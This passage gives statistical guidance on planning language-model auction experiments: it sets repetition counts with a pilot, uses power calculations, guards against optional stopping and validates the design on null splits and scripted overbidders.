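There is no standard number of rounds. In *The Dice Roll Method*, Żatuchin (2026) first published fixed tiers for how many times to repeat a prompt about brand recommendations, then withdrew them after finding that they were based on synthetic data. The corrected version uses a pilot to set the number of repetitions. An auction experiment that compares two prompts could use the following plan.

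1. **Run a pilot.** Play about ten short sessions per prompt, with several wordings and opponents if the final claim will cover them. Discard any session design that produces many invalid moves.
2. **Estimate the variation.** Calculate the standard deviation of the session averages, and find out which source contributes most. In a safety benchmark that Messing examined, disagreement between AI judges dominated. Using three judges and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with eight repetitions and two more prompts cost 120 times as much and gained only another 5%.
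3. **Choose the smallest difference that matters.** It should come from lost payoff or from the decision at stake, and not from the difference that the pilot happened to show.
4. **Calculate the number of sessions.** With a standard deviation of 4.7 and a smallest important difference of 2, the formula for two conditions gives 88 sessions per prompt.
5. **Fix the analysis.** Write down the main measure, the unit of analysis, the treatment of invalid moves, the tests, any equivalence margin and the rule for stopping.

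The result of the fourth step is less certain than it looks. If the 4.7 comes from ten sessions, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 3.3 to 8.7, and the required number of sessions from about 40 to 300. Planning for a standard deviation towards the upper end of that range requires more sessions but is safer. Results from other models can supplement the pilot. Qiu found that earlier results from ten coding systems could be used to predict how much a typical new system's score would vary when its tasks came from a few repositories, usually to within 3%.

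The stopping rule matters because it is easy to run more sessions with language models. Suppose an evaluator checks the results at five equally spaced points, the last after all the planned sessions, and stops as soon as the difference is significant at the 5% level. If there is no real difference, the evaluator will still report one about 14% of the time.

Before the main run, the evaluator can test the plan on cases with known answers. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* compares two samples of the same model, so any difference between them must be noise. For an auction, the evaluator would randomly label half of one agent's sessions "A" and the other half "B", repeat this many times, and check that the analysis finds a difference in only about 5% of the splits. The evaluator would then run scripted bidders that overbid by the smallest amount that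 matters, with realistic variation between sessions, and check whether the analysis detects the overbidding 80% of the time with the planned number of sessions.
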